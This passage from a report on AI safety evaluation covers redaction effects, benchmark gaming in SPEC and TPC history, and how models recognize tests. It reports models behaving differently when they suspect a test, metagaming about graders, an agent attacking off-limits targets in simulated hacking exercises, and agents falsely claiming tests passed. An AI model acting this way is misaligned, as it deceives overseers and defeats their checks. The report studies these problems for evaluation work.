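The evaluator has to assume a limit on how often the missing users' turns fail to get a useful range. If their turns fail at most twice as often as the visible users' turns, the overall failure rate is at most 13. If they fail at most ten times as often, it is at most 37. A larger sample of the visible traffic would make the visible rate of 10 more precise, but the range from 7 to 37 would hardly narrow.

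Leaving out even a small share of traffic can substantially understate the failure rate if that traffic fails much more often than the rest. For example, if 1 percent of traffic is missing and fails 100 times as often as the visible traffic, the overall failure rate is 1.99 times the visible rate. Evaluators should therefore ask which users are missing as well as how many.

A comparison between two models is safer, provided that the failure rate is higher in the missing traffic by the same factor for both. A 20 percent drop in the visible rate then means a 20 percent drop overall. If the factors differ, the comparison can be wrong. Suppose the old model fails 10 times per 100,000 in all traffic, while the new one fails 8 times per 100,000 in the visible traffic and 16 times per 100,000 in the missing 30 percent. The new model looks better in the visible traffic, but its overall rate is 10.4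 per 100,000, slightly worse than the old model's.

### How redaction changes a test

Redaction can hide a failure. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to report a bug, and a settings file contains the company's database password. A careless agent copies the whole file into a public bug report. If redaction has replaced the password with a placeholder, the agent still copies the file, but the report contains no password, so the grader records a pass.

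The same redaction could also cause a failure if the task requires the agent to log in to the database, because the placeholder won't work. The agent may then search the machine for another password, which it would have had no reason to do in the real session. So an evaluator can't assume redaction always makes a model look safer. A row of placeholders may also look artificial enough for the model to suspect a test.

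Replacing personal details inconsistently causes subtler errors. Suppose a customer named Alice becomes Maria in an email and Joan in the customer database. The agent can't find Maria's order and may invent one, which the grader records as a fabrication. In a codebase, a test can fail if an address changes in the test but not in the file it checks.

Redaction software can also remove text that isn't personal information, such as part of a math exercise. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) used a language model to check the redactions in 1,000 tutoring transcripts and write plausible replacements for the missing text. Without such repairs, a grader might be unable to tell whether a tutor had answered correctly.

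How well redaction software works depends heavily on the text. In *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), a program that searched only for fixed patterns caught 88.9 percent of the personal details in a sample task based on résumés, but missed every name it had not been given in advance. Three other designs caught all of the details. On *RedactionBench* (2026), a harder test with 200 documents, the best systems averaged only 0.71. The score is based on two standard measures of overlap that each equal 1 for a perfect match.

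### Few direct measurements

Several recent studies measure how well redaction protects people, but very few measure how it changes the result of a safety evaluation. *Redacting Personal Data* leaves for future work even the simpler question of whether placeholders affect the quality of a model's answers. The closest evidence from deployment simulation comes from the GPT-5.5 system card, where OpenAI suspects that removing personal details made its grader report fabrications that had not occurred. OpenAI did not publish the size of that effect.

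Other studies measure how well filtered text keeps its meaning or stays useful for other purposes. *SurrogateShield* (2026) uses 1,124 queries to compare placeholders with surrogates, which are realistic false values of the same type. Surrogates preserved more of the meaning, and attackers recovered fewer of the original details. But a sentence with a false password means nearly the same as one with the real password, so a measure of similarity in meaning may not detect that difference, which matters for safety.

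*SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring changes in behavior. One of its tests randomly masks between 10 and 90 percent of the words in agents' instructions, has a language model fill the gaps, and compares how well agents do on the original and altered tasks. However, real redaction removes particular kinds of words, and removing a password is unlikely to affect a model in the same way as changing a random verb.

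### Remedies and their privacy costs

Replacing private details with consistent surrogates can preserve much of a task that privacy filtering would otherwise damage. For example, the developer can change the name "Alice" to "Maria" everywhere in a session, including files and tool results. If the developer also replaces a database password, the evaluator can set up a copy of the database that accepts the false one. The agent can then log in, and if it publishes the password, the grader can detect the leak without exposing any real data.

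The software that writes the surrogates has to vary them enough. If every customer is renamed Maria, an agent may well send an order to the wrong one. Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, found that a small model kept repeating the names from its instructions whatever text it received. They reduced the repetition by varying the examples in the instructions.

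Surrogates protect privacy imperfectly because a consistent story still contains many true details. In Wen and Li's interviews, attackers identified about a third of the speakers even after specific details were replaced. Using the same surrogate in all of a user's sessions would preserve long-term patterns, such as growing emotional reliance on a model, but it would also let an attacker combine clues across sessions, as in the AOL logs. A false detail may also point to an uninvolved person.

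Running the evaluation inside a secure environment leaves the text unchanged. The evaluator sends the candidate model and grader to where the developer stores the conversations, and only totals leave that environment. Williams and colleagues published only totals and comparisons, though they also removed identifying details first. An outside evaluator could run their own grader in the same way, which would reduce the need to trust the developer's measurements.

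But the developer has to keep the original conversations, and an intruder or a dishonest employee might read them. *Bunker* (2009), a paper on a system for recording network traffic, makes this objection to storing raw traces and anonymizing them later. Totals can also reveal private information. If a grader counts 31 failures when one person's conversations are included and 30 when they are not, anyone who sees both totals knows that the person's conversations contain a failure. A malicious evaluator could write a grader that counts mentions of a particular person's illness.

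Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to each total. A number ε sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 1, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 2.7. If one person can add at most *c* failures to a count, the standard method adds noise with a typical size (standard deviation) of

√2 · *c* / ε.

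For ε = 1 and *c* = 1, the noise is about 1.4, which is tolerable even for a count of 10. If one person can add 50 failures (*c* = 50), the noise is about 71 and a count of 10 is useless, though a count of 1,000 would still be accurate to about 7 percent. An evaluator could reduce the noise by using only one turn per person, but this would give heavy users too little weight.

Each additional question weakens the privacy protection. Reiss and colleagues note that a trace's owner therefore has to restrict who may ask questions, and that it is hard to decide how much noise to add. Differential privacy also protects individuals but not company secrets, because it is designed to keep totals accurate.

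Consented datasets such as WildChat let anyone inspect the conversations and repeat an evaluation. Sheahan and Carroll suspected that people who volunteer their chats would share fewer sensitive ones. They urge developers to check newer public datasets against the misbehavior rates in their private data, which would show outsiders how large the errors are.

Consent does not settle the privacy question. Users can agree only for themselves, but their conversations may describe a friend's illness or contain a colleague's code. People who agreed in 2023 probably did not expect that an AI agent might identify them for a few dollars, and they cannot withdraw copies of their conversations that others have already downloaded.

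A developer can measure the effect of filtering by running the same model and grader on the traffic before and after filtering. Suppose the misbehavior rate is 14 per 100,000 turns in all traffic, 10 after the developer removes the users who opted out, and 8 after it redacts the remaining conversations. Removing users divided the rate by 1.4, and redaction divided it by a further 1.25. If later filtering has the same effects, the developer can multiply a filtered rate by 1.75 (1.4 × 1.25) to estimate the rate in all traffic.

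The second comparison needs only conversations that the developer is already allowed to use, so it is surprising that published examples are rare. It does require access to the unredacted text, which carries the same risk as a secure environment. The first comparison raises a more serious objection because it uses conversations from people who refused to let the developer use their data to improve its models. Using those conversations in a test to decide whether to release or retrain a model comes very close to what they refused. The developer could ask a random sample of them for permission to make this one measurement. Those who agreed might still differ from those who refused again, but the misbehavior rate in their conversations would give the evaluator some evidence for choosing between a limit of twice the visible rate and a limit of ten times that rate.

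## Benchmark gaming and models that recognize tests

Privacy filtering can distort a result even when no one is trying to improve it, but companies also want their products to do well in tests. A product can score better than it deserves if its developer tunes it to the test's inputs, or if it detects that a test is running and behaves differently during the test.

Suppose a company knows that evaluators will ask its coding agent to clean up one particular folder. If it trains the agent on that folder until the agent never deletes anything there by mistake, it has tuned the agent to the test. The agent would treat the same folder as carefully in real use, but evaluators would learn little about how it treats other folders. Now suppose the agent recognizes tests and asks for permission only then. Even a test with typical folders would overstate how cautious the agent is in real use.

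In the earlier notation, tuning lowers *m*(*x*) in the tested situations and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. If the product detects tests, *m*(*x*) has one value in tests and another in deployment. Fresh, representative inputs reveal tuning, but they reveal test detection only if the product can't distinguish them from real use.

### Compilers and the SPEC suites

SPEC, an industry group, publishes suites of programs for measuring processor speed. A compiler translates each program into machine instructions, so a better compiler can raise the same processor's score. The first suite, released in 1989, had ten programs, most of them real applications. But one, matrix300, only multiplied matrices and spent 99 percent of its time in a single line of code.

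Several companies therefore bought or developed compilers that sped up that line. According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, one such compiler made matrix300 more than nine times as fast on an IBM workstation but had essentially no effect on the running times of eight of the ten programs. The workstation now ran matrix300 about 730 times as fast as SPEC's reference computer, but the other programs only about 30 to 140 times as fast. SPEC's overall score was the geometric mean of the ten ratios, so a ninefold gain on one program raised the score by a factor of 9<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 25 percent.

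The compiler used blocking, which processes matrices in small pieces that fit in the cache. Blocking is a real improvement that helps any program that multiplies large matrices. The score misled buyers because few of them had programs that did mostly that. SPEC had also included matrix300 to exercise the memory system, but with blocking the benchmark hardly did so. SPEC responded by leaving matrix300 out of its 1992 suite.

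Vendors can also tune narrowly for benchmarks built from real applications. One program in SPEC's 2017 suites, xalancbmk, converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. In 2024, SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had sped it up with an optimization that relied on prior knowledge of SPEC's code and data and had little use elsewhere. SPEC added a note to the affected results, which numbered more than 2,600 according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. It kept them in its database for reference but refused to publish any more results that used the optimization.

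ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compares one of these results with a newer processor's result, obtained with a compiler that lacked the optimization. The newer processor was faster on nine of ten programs but much slower on xalancbmk. ServeTheHome estimates that the optimization raised overall scores by less than 10 percent, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two similar processors.

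SPEC based its ruling on a rule for the 2017 suites that requires optimizations to improve a class of programs larger than the suites themselves. For the 2026 suites, SPEC also bans "benchmark specials" by name and sets out how to identify them. An optimization is a benchmark special if SPEC-specific information, such as a program's name or file path, triggers it. It is not one if it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75 percent. If both criteria or neither apply, SPEC considers softer evidence, such as how specific the optimization's preconditions are.

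The ban on name triggers deals with detection, and the 1.75 percent criterion deals with tuning. Neither would have excluded the compilers that used blocking to speed up matrix300, because blocking also helps real programs. Matrix300 gave blocking too much weight, and a rule against useless optimizations can't correct that.

### The database council and Oracle

Eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in 1988, after database vendors had spent years advertising results from tests they had altered to suit themselves. Its first benchmark, TPC-A, measured how many simple bank transactions a system could process per second. In April 1993, the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called discrete transactions to its database solely to inflate its TPC-A results.

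Oracle replied that it had followed the rules, which did not mention benchmark specials. Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, concedes that Oracle had a point. The council never decided whether the option was a benchmark special. In September 1993, however, it banned anything whose primary purpose is to improve benchmark results without a corresponding benefit in real applications. The ban took effect in June 1994. Oracle chose not to test its option against the new rule and had withdrawn all its results by October 1994.

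A feature's primary purpose is hard to prove. In the specification for a later benchmark, the TPC (2010) lists evidence to consider, such as whether the vendor documents the feature, whether the vendor discourages customers from using it, and whether any customers use it. No single item is decisive, and the TPC asks which way the evidence clearly points, without requiring certainty.

Such rules leave a lot of room for interpretation. *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007), by someone who worked for DEC, a competing computer maker, recalls that DEC pushed hard for the ban and added a feature only if some class of real applications could use it. By this account, though, TPC benchmarks inspired some of DEC's features, and the company interpreted unclear rules in its own favor whenever it could.

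Because of the dispute, the council also began requiring one of its certified auditors to approve each result before publication. Previously, competitors could challenge a result only after it was published, by which time the vendor had already advertised it. SPEC has no independent auditors. Instead, it assumes that testers are honest, encourages peer review, and requires enough detail for others to repeat the test.

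Even when testers are honest, a rising score is hard to interpret. The best TPC-A result rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692. Shanley attributes this 111-fold increase partly to better hardware and software, including fixes for faults the benchmark had exposed. But the first results were also poorly optimized, and vendors learned from one another how to run the test. A misbehavior rate that falls from one model to the next can have similarly mixed causes.

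### Phones that recognized a benchmark

In 2013, the technology site AnandTech reported that one version of Samsung's Galaxy S4 phone ran its graphics chip at up to 533 megahertz in certain benchmark apps but at no more than 480 in other apps. The phone's software detected the benchmarks using a list of their names, so the same calculations would have run more slowly in an app with another name.

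In 2018, UL, the company behind the 3DMark benchmark, ran a private copy of its test under a different name. Several Huawei phones scored much lower on the copy, and UL removed them from its rankings. UL's rules forbid devices from detecting the benchmark and changing their behavior in response.

UL changed only the name, so the difference in scores had to come from detection. Evaluators of language models can't run an equally clean experiment. A model can respond to anything in the text, such as an exam-style question, an unusually tidy set of files or a user who never makes typos, and nobody can remove every cue without changing the task.

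### SWE-bench Verified and leaked answers

In SWE-bench Verified, AI agents try to fix real bugs reported in open-source projects, and the benchmark then runs tests on their code. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

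Training a model on the test problems has the same effect as tuning it for them, even when no one intends it. Public repositories contain both the bug reports and the programmers' fixes, and AI developers train models on large amounts of public code. The problems therefore leaked into training data even though they came from real projects.

Leaked answers and faulty tests also make each other worse. Suppose the tests for 10 percent of the problems accept only the original programmer's fix, down to the name of a new function. An agent that solves every problem by its own reasoning would score about 90 percent, while one that remembers the original fixes could score 100 percent. Scores above about 90 percent would then reflect memory more than skill.

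### Three measures of evaluation awareness

Deployment simulation is meant to avoid detection as well as tuning, because its inputs come from real use. Williams and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.2, using three measures of evaluation awareness:

- **Detection when asked.** A separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads a whole conversation or trajectory and decides whether it came from real use or a test.
- **Stated awareness.** A monitor reads the model's reasoning and checks whether the model says that it is in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.
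- **Metagaming.** A monitor checks whether the model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or oversee its work.

The researchers applied these measures to real conversations, simulated ones and several conventional evaluations. The table gives the share of each that showed awareness.

| Source | Detection when asked | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
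| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (a mathematics contest) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

A model's ability to detect tests when asked doesn't show that it would have thought about tests without the question, or changed its behavior if it had. The detector mostly relied on obvious formatting cues, such as a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Its false alarms in real traffic often involved people who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

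In the SWE-bench row, GPT-5.2 produced no statements that it was in an alignment test, which is reasonable since SWE-bench tests coding skill, but the detector classified every trajectory as a test. Stated awareness can't replace the detector because a model may be able to recognize a test without mentioning it.

Metagaming covers more than evaluation awareness. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a model that knows its user is real is still metagaming if it obeys only because a monitor might catch a violation. A metagaming model can also be wrong about what its graders want. This broader scope may explain the row for reward hacking, where some coding tasks were impossible. An impossible task gives a model reason to wonder how someone will check its answer, even if it doesn't suspect a test of its alignment.

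A model can also get better at recognizing tests without any training aimed at them. The same post reports that during one stretch of capabilities training for OpenAI's o3, which included no alignment tests, the rate at which the model stated awareness of being tested in alignment tests rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

A worst case shows how much recognition could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 100,000 turns when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of turns, the measured rate per 100,000 is

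(1 − *a*) · 100.

With the detector's figures for *a*, this gives 94.6 in real deployment, 94.9 in the simulation and at most 1.1 in any conventional evaluation, so the simulation would almost exactly match deployment while the conventional evaluations would miss nearly everything.

However, the close match comes from favorable conditions. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a candidate model has to take over from another model. The conversations also came from ChatGPT, where tools matter less than in a coding agent's work.

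### Awareness in GPT-6 Astra's simulated tasks

The simulation matched the original traffic much less closely when OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on its employees' coding tasks with simulated tool results. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of trajectories, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76 percent in the original traffic.

OpenAI points out that several models produced the original traffic, so the 0.76 percent is not Astra's rate in real use. It considers Astra's 42.6 percent score on the realism test described earlier more informative. It also reports nearly identical rates of metagaming in production and simulation.

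Astra showed awareness more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in the same simulation. The mixture of models doesn't explain that difference, though it is a fair objection to comparing 9.6 with 0.76 percent. The realism test doesn't explain it either, because its judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra may detect things that model misses. The similar metagaming rates are more reassuring, but they are hard to reconcile with such a large difference in awareness unless the two monitors measure rather different things.

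Test awareness matters most here if it explains why Astra received about half as many severe flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra mentioned a test in 9.6 percent of its trajectories, or about 5,200. If those tasks were of average risk, perfect behavior in them would have lowered its severe-flag rate by only about 10 percent. But risky tasks may look the most like tests, and 5,200 trajectories could easily include enough of them to account for the whole difference.

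OpenAI checked this by excluding every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. On the remaining tasks, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer severe flags than its predecessor, compared with 53 percent fewer across all tasks. This is good evidence that stated awareness did not produce the improvement. It can't rule out unstated awareness, which critics emphasize because Astra's reasoning generally reveals less than its predecessor's.

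Critics also see signs of tuning. Astra improved most on tests related to a recent security incident. In the hacking test mentioned earlier, for example, the rate of attacks on off-limits systems fell from 55.4 percent to zero. In simulated office work under the default instructions, the rate of unintended outcomes fell less, from 8.0 to 3.0 percent. OpenAI replies that it did not design training tasks to target the off-limits test and that it wrote some other tests after Astra's training ended. In one of those later tests, which measures whether a model works around a warning, the failure rate fell from 64 to 19 percent. OpenAI could not have trained Astra on that test, but it could have trained it on similar situations.

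OpenAI's system card also reports results from two outside organizations that tested Astra before release. One of them, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, found stated awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

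The UK government's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that a target is fake, these results overstate the danger. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. The institute adds that models from other developers have taken such actions after wrongly describing parts of a real environment as simulated.

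### Realistic sessions without replay

An evaluation can look real without replaying deployment traces. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They started with Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and writes the tool results for the model under test. Its sessions were often unconvincing, with oddly convenient tools or obviously fake results, so they studied the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and gave Petri similar tools, instructions and ways of managing a long session.

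For comparison, the researchers used recordings of the institute's staff working with Claude Code. A language model summarized the task in each recording, and the improved version of Petri built a new session around that task. The researchers then showed models a real session and a constructed one and asked which was more likely to be a test. Most models did worse than chance. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time.

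Evaluators can therefore get much of the realism of a replay without using any recorded messages in the test. The tasks still came from a trace, so the study shows only that the sessions built around them can be artificial. Scores below 50 percent also need careful interpretation, because a judge who is right only 30 percent of the time has noticed a real difference but misread it, and could be right 70 percent of the time by reversing every answer. The researchers describe all the scores as near chance, so this is probably a minor problem here.

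The models could still recognize the institute's tests for sabotage, in which they had to help with AI safety research that they might have a motive to undermine. Souly and colleagues distinguish between test awareness caused by the environment, such as a fake-looking tool result, and by the task itself. Their improvements mostly removed the first kind, but the models often gave the sensitivity and high stakes of the sabotage tasks as their reason for suspecting a test.

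If a task makes a model suspect it is being tested, the test is still representative as long as the same task raises that suspicion in deployment. For example, a model that wonders about a test whenever someone asks it to change another model's values will also wonder when a real researcher asks. But few people currently give models such tasks, so a model may have good reason to treat them as tests. Replaying a deployment trace doesn't solve this problem, because the trace contains hardly any of these tasks.

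### How a developer could game a trace

Recorded conversations are hard for a model to recognize as tests, but a developer can still tune the model to them. The ChatGPT conversations in the study by Williams and colleagues came from people who had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the same pool could supply both training data and test prefixes. OpenAI's post on metagaming also describes developers building evaluations from misbehavior they catch in deployment, then improving their models' scores on those evaluations.

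A very small overlap between training and test data can ruin a forecast if it includes most of the turns where the candidate would fail. Suppose the old model lied about its work in 100 turns of a million-turn trace, and the candidate would lie in mostly the same places. The developer trains the candidate on those 100 turns, 0.01 percent of the trace, then replays the whole trace. If the candidate has only memorized the right answers, the forecast falls from 10 lies per 100,000 turns to almost zero, while the rate in new conversations stays at 10 per 100,000.

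The developer can avoid this by setting aside some users' conversations before training, or by testing only on conversations recorded after the training data was complete. If the training taught the model to be honest in general, it will fail less often in those conversations too. This resembles SPEC's requirement that an optimization speed up an independent program. Public traces offer less protection because later models may have trained on them, and outsiders usually can't check. WildChat, for example, has been available since 2024.

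The developer also chooses the recording window, the filters and the graders. Suppose it tries every combination of four windows, three sets of filters and two graders, and each of the 24 combinations yields 25 failures on average, varying by about five due to chance. If the 24 counts were independent, the lowest would be about 15, and reporting only that count would understate the failure rate by about 40 percent. Real combinations share much of their data, which reduces this effect. But some choices also bias the result, such as using a grader that passes every borderline case.

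### Forecasts, preregistration and audits

Publishing a forecast and checking it after release protects against only some of these practices. If the developer recorded its prefixes in an unusually quiet week, or trained the model on them, the rate in new conversations will be higher than the forecast. But the forecast and the measured rate normally depend on the same filters and graders, so the two can match even if a lenient grader has halved both.

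Preregistration, which OpenAI used for GPT-5.4, can't stop a developer from trying 24 combinations beforehand and registering the one that gives the most flattering result. An outside auditor could choose the sample and grade it again, but would need access to the private conversations.

| Practice | Forecast checked after release | Preregistration | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a quiet recording window | Exposes the error | Prevents a later change of window | Auditor can choose another window |
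| Training on the test conversations | Exposes the error | Little protection | Auditor needs the training records |
| Filtering out risky traffic | Little protection | Makes the filter public, but not its effect | Auditor needs the unfiltered traffic |
| Using a lenient grader | Little protection | Fixes the grader, however lenient | Auditor can use another grader |

SPEC can manage without auditors because anyone can obtain the programs and the machine and repeat a test. Nobody outside the developer can repeat a test that replays private conversations, so the database council's practice of requiring approval before publication is a better model for such tests. An auditor could work inside a secure environment like the one described earlier and publish only totals.

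Such an audit would take time, and outside testers often have little of it. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of those days.

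## Synthetic tasks modeled on traces

Some evaluators cannot access private traces, and others need situations that rarely appear in them. Both can use synthetic tasks, which may still draw heavily on a trace. Methods for making these tasks range from exact replay, which leaves the trace unchanged, to free invention, which uses no trace.

| Method | What it keeps | What the evaluator can vary |
|---|---|---|
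| Exact replay | Every recorded detail, including those nobody has noticed | Only the system under test |
| Perturbed trace | Nearly everything | Small details, such as timing or wording |
| Recombined trace | Each user's recorded behavior | Which users appear, and how many |
| Model fitted to a trace | The patterns its builder chose to include | Any property in the model, one at a time |
| Tasks written from scratch | Whatever the designer knows about real use | Anything |

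Feitelson describes a method called input shaking, which moves some jobs' arrival times in a trace by small random amounts and repeats the simulation many times. If one scheduler beats another on the original log but not on the shaken versions, its advantage was probably a coincidence of timing. An AI evaluator could similarly reword a user's request to see whether a failure depends on one phrase.

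Larger changes can break connections within the trace. Suppose the jobs in a log keep a machine 70 percent busy and the experimenter wants to test it at 80 percent. A common method is to multiply every gap between jobs by 7/8, but this also shortens each simulated day to 21 hours. Similarly, an evaluator might raise the stakes of an agent session by changing "staging server" to "production server" in the user's request. If the recorded tool results still describe a staging server, the candidate model sees a contradiction that the edit introduced.

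### The case for and against workload models

The arrival rate is a parameter of a workload model, so researchers can raise the load without shortening the daily cycle. Feitelson also points out that a model's builders know which properties are correlated, and that they can leave out misleading entries, such as a job that the system killed several times for exceeding its limits before it finished.

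The main drawback is still that a model omits whatever its builder overlooked or thought unimportant. Many models leave out the difference between day and night because their builders reasoned that only the busiest hours matter. This omission hid the benefit of the scheduler described earlier, which favors short, newly submitted jobs.

That scheduler makes long jobs wait. In an invented example, a machine can do 100 units of work an hour. Between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., users submit 60 units of short jobs and 80 units of long jobs an hour. The scheduler finishes the short jobs promptly and postpones 40 units of long jobs an hour, so 400 units are waiting at 6 p.m. The machine clears them by 10 p.m. and is free for the next morning's short jobs. In a model without nights, the daytime demand never stops, so the postponed jobs pile up and eventually compete with the short ones.

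In Feitelson's simulations, this scheduler did better than EASY, the ordinary backfilling scheduler, only when there was a daily cycle, because it used night hours that EASY left idle. Nobody had designed it to exploit the night, so a modeler would have had no particular reason to include a daily cycle.

A model of agent sessions could omit an equally important pattern in user behavior. For example, users might approve more commands without reading them as a session gets longer. A model that draws each approval independently might have the right share of careless approvals overall, but too few late in a session, when the agent may already have access to more systems.

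### Resampling users

Feitelson's compromise is the resampling method mentioned earlier, which recombines the recorded behavior of whole users. It has five steps:

1. Split the log into one stream of jobs per user, and drop users who appear only close to its start or end.
2. Divide the others into long-term users, who are active through much of the log, and temporary users, who are active for a few weeks or months.
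3. Draw a starting population with the usual number of each. Start each user in an arbitrary week of their recorded activity, but keep the day of the week and the time of day.
4. Add new temporary users every simulated week, beginning with their first recorded job. When a long-term user's record runs out, start it again after a pause.
5. Let the users react, so that each waits for one job to finish before submitting the next. If a delay pushes the next job past the end of a working session, it moves to the following session.

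Each user's stream still contains habits that nobody has noticed. The experimenter can still raise the load by adding users, or study the effect of bursts by oversampling the users who cause them. Feitelson's group ran a thousand resampled simulations for each of several logs, and the result from the original log usually fell well within the range of the resampled results. The result for a machine called Blue Horizon did not, which was a warning that the recorded users' behavior did not suit the simulated scheduler.

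An agent version could split a trace by user in the same way and oversample users who give agents access to live systems. It would restore each user's files and let a simulated user respond to the candidate model. Simulating an agent's user is harder than simulating a supercomputer user, who only decides when to submit the next recorded job, because the agent's user has to decide what to say.

Replaying several sessions adds another difficulty, because if the candidate writes different code on Monday, Tuesday's recorded request may concern a bug that no longer exists. Restoring the recorded files every morning would fix this but would also hide damage that builds up over several days.

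### Simulated users for recorded sessions

Two recent systems simulate the user within a single session. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 109 coding tasks drawn from 11,260 recorded sessions in public collections. The tasks come from sessions in which the user sent several messages, the agent changed code in a public project, and other people could reproduce the work. The agent under test receives the user's first message and a copy of the project in its original state. After each of the agent's turns, a language model playing the user either stays silent or sends a message based on what the real user said. A grader then checks the final code against a list of goals fixed in advance. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 63 percent of the tasks and needed the least correction.

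The selection discarded 99 percent of the sessions, including those whose main purpose involved private credentials, live services or deploying software. *RealClawBench* similarly keeps only sessions whose starting state it can reconstruct and whose content is safe to publish. These rules make sense for a test of coding skill, but they remove many of the situations in which an agent could do serious harm.

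*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the simulated user a model of what the real user wanted, what would satisfy them, and what prompted each request. For example, if the real user complained that the agent committed a change too early, the simulated user complains only if the new agent also commits too early.

To test this, the researchers replayed 89 sessions with two versions of one agent. They told one to repeat actions that the real user had objected to and the other to avoid them. Their score for each replay was

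*s* · (*n*<sub>real</sub> + 1) / (*n*<sub>sim</sub> + 1),

where *s* is the share of goals the agent met, and the two values of *n* count the real and simulated user's messages after the opening request. With the new simulator, the agent that avoided the objectionable actions won 66.3 percent of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. With SWE-Together's simulator it won 55.6 percent, which could be due to chance. When an agent left the recorded path, that simulator mostly accepted whatever it did or told it to continue, and 96.1 percent of its replays contained at least one such passive turn. The new simulator did this in 5.6 percent of replays, but in about half it asked for extra work that the real user had never requested.

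The scoring formula is better suited to testing convenience than safety. The score falls when the user has to send another message, so an agent that asks before deleting files scores lower than one that deletes them without asking and happens to be right.

### TraceDance

An evaluation that grades only the agent's next turn doesn't need a simulated user. In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a written description of a bad behavior, such as claiming that tests passed without running them, into a benchmark of 5 to 50 cases from recorded sessions. They had 252,557 de-identified sessions from two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. Most of these agents ran on Doubao models from ByteDance, which employs most of the researchers.

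Having a language model read every session would cost too much, so a small program called an anchor first searches for visible signs of the behavior. A cheap language model then checks each match. On average, a successful request took about 128,000 session scans, which yielded 706 candidates and about 40 finished cases. If no existing anchor fits the request, a stronger model writes one and revises it after trial runs.

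One request concerned agents that install a software package and use it without adding it to the project's list of required packages. The first anchor matched only sessions in which the agent edited the list later, so it excluded agents that never corrected the omission. Removing this condition increased the number of matching sessions from 3 to 32.

TraceDance cuts each session just before the decision being tested. For a risky action, the prefix ends before the action. For a response to an error, it includes the error, and for a claim about finished work, it includes the work and its results. The candidate model writes one turn, and none of its commands run. The method can therefore use sessions that depend on private code or internal company tools, which SWE-Together has to discard. Three language models score the response from 0 to 5 against a rubric for the behavior being tested, and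 the response passes if its average score is at least 4.

The system produced 107 benchmarks with 4,125 cases. Nine models passed 26.7 percent of the cases on average, with individual rates from 22.9 to 33.5 percent. They passed 67.9 percent of the cases that only required writing a valid tool call, but 8.1 percent of those that required checking something before proceeding.

A response can fail without showing the bad behavior being tested. In one session, an error message showed that a library had to go into a virtual environment, a separate space for one project's software. Kimi-K3 created one and passed. Claude Opus 4.8 first checked whether the library was already available, which was harmless, and failed with a score of 2. Of all failed responses, 38.1 percent showed the bad behavior, while 57.0 percent avoided it but did not meet the rest of the rubric. About 73 percent of responses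 failed, so only about 28 percent of all responses showed the bad behavior.

Grading a single turn may also penalize models that plan before they act. Responses that began by writing a to-do list passed 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 30.8 percent for other responses to the same cases. Some of the models that wrote a list first might have made the required check one turn later.

Every case comes from a point where an earlier agent misbehaved, so the 28 percent is conditional in the same way as Anthropic's resampled incidents and is not a misbehavior rate for deployment. Min and colleagues make the same point about their pass rates. Anchors also favor failures that leave a clear mark in the log. The anchor for false reassurance found only 42 of the 67 cases that a language model had found by reading sessions directly, and it missed problems that a user had reported without any tool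 error. The researchers also tested whether selecting cases from related models' failures hurt a newer Doubao model's score, and ruled out a disadvantage of more than about three percentage points.

Two people reviewed a sample of 100 cases, and both confirmed the bad behavior in 84. The automated graders agreed with people on 81 percent of pass-or-fail decisions, but a grader that failed every response would have agreed 83.3 percent of the time, because people passed only 16.7 percent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.40 between the graders and people and only 0.31 between the people themselves, so the rubrics evidently leave a lot of room for disagreement.

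### Rewritten sessions and invented ones

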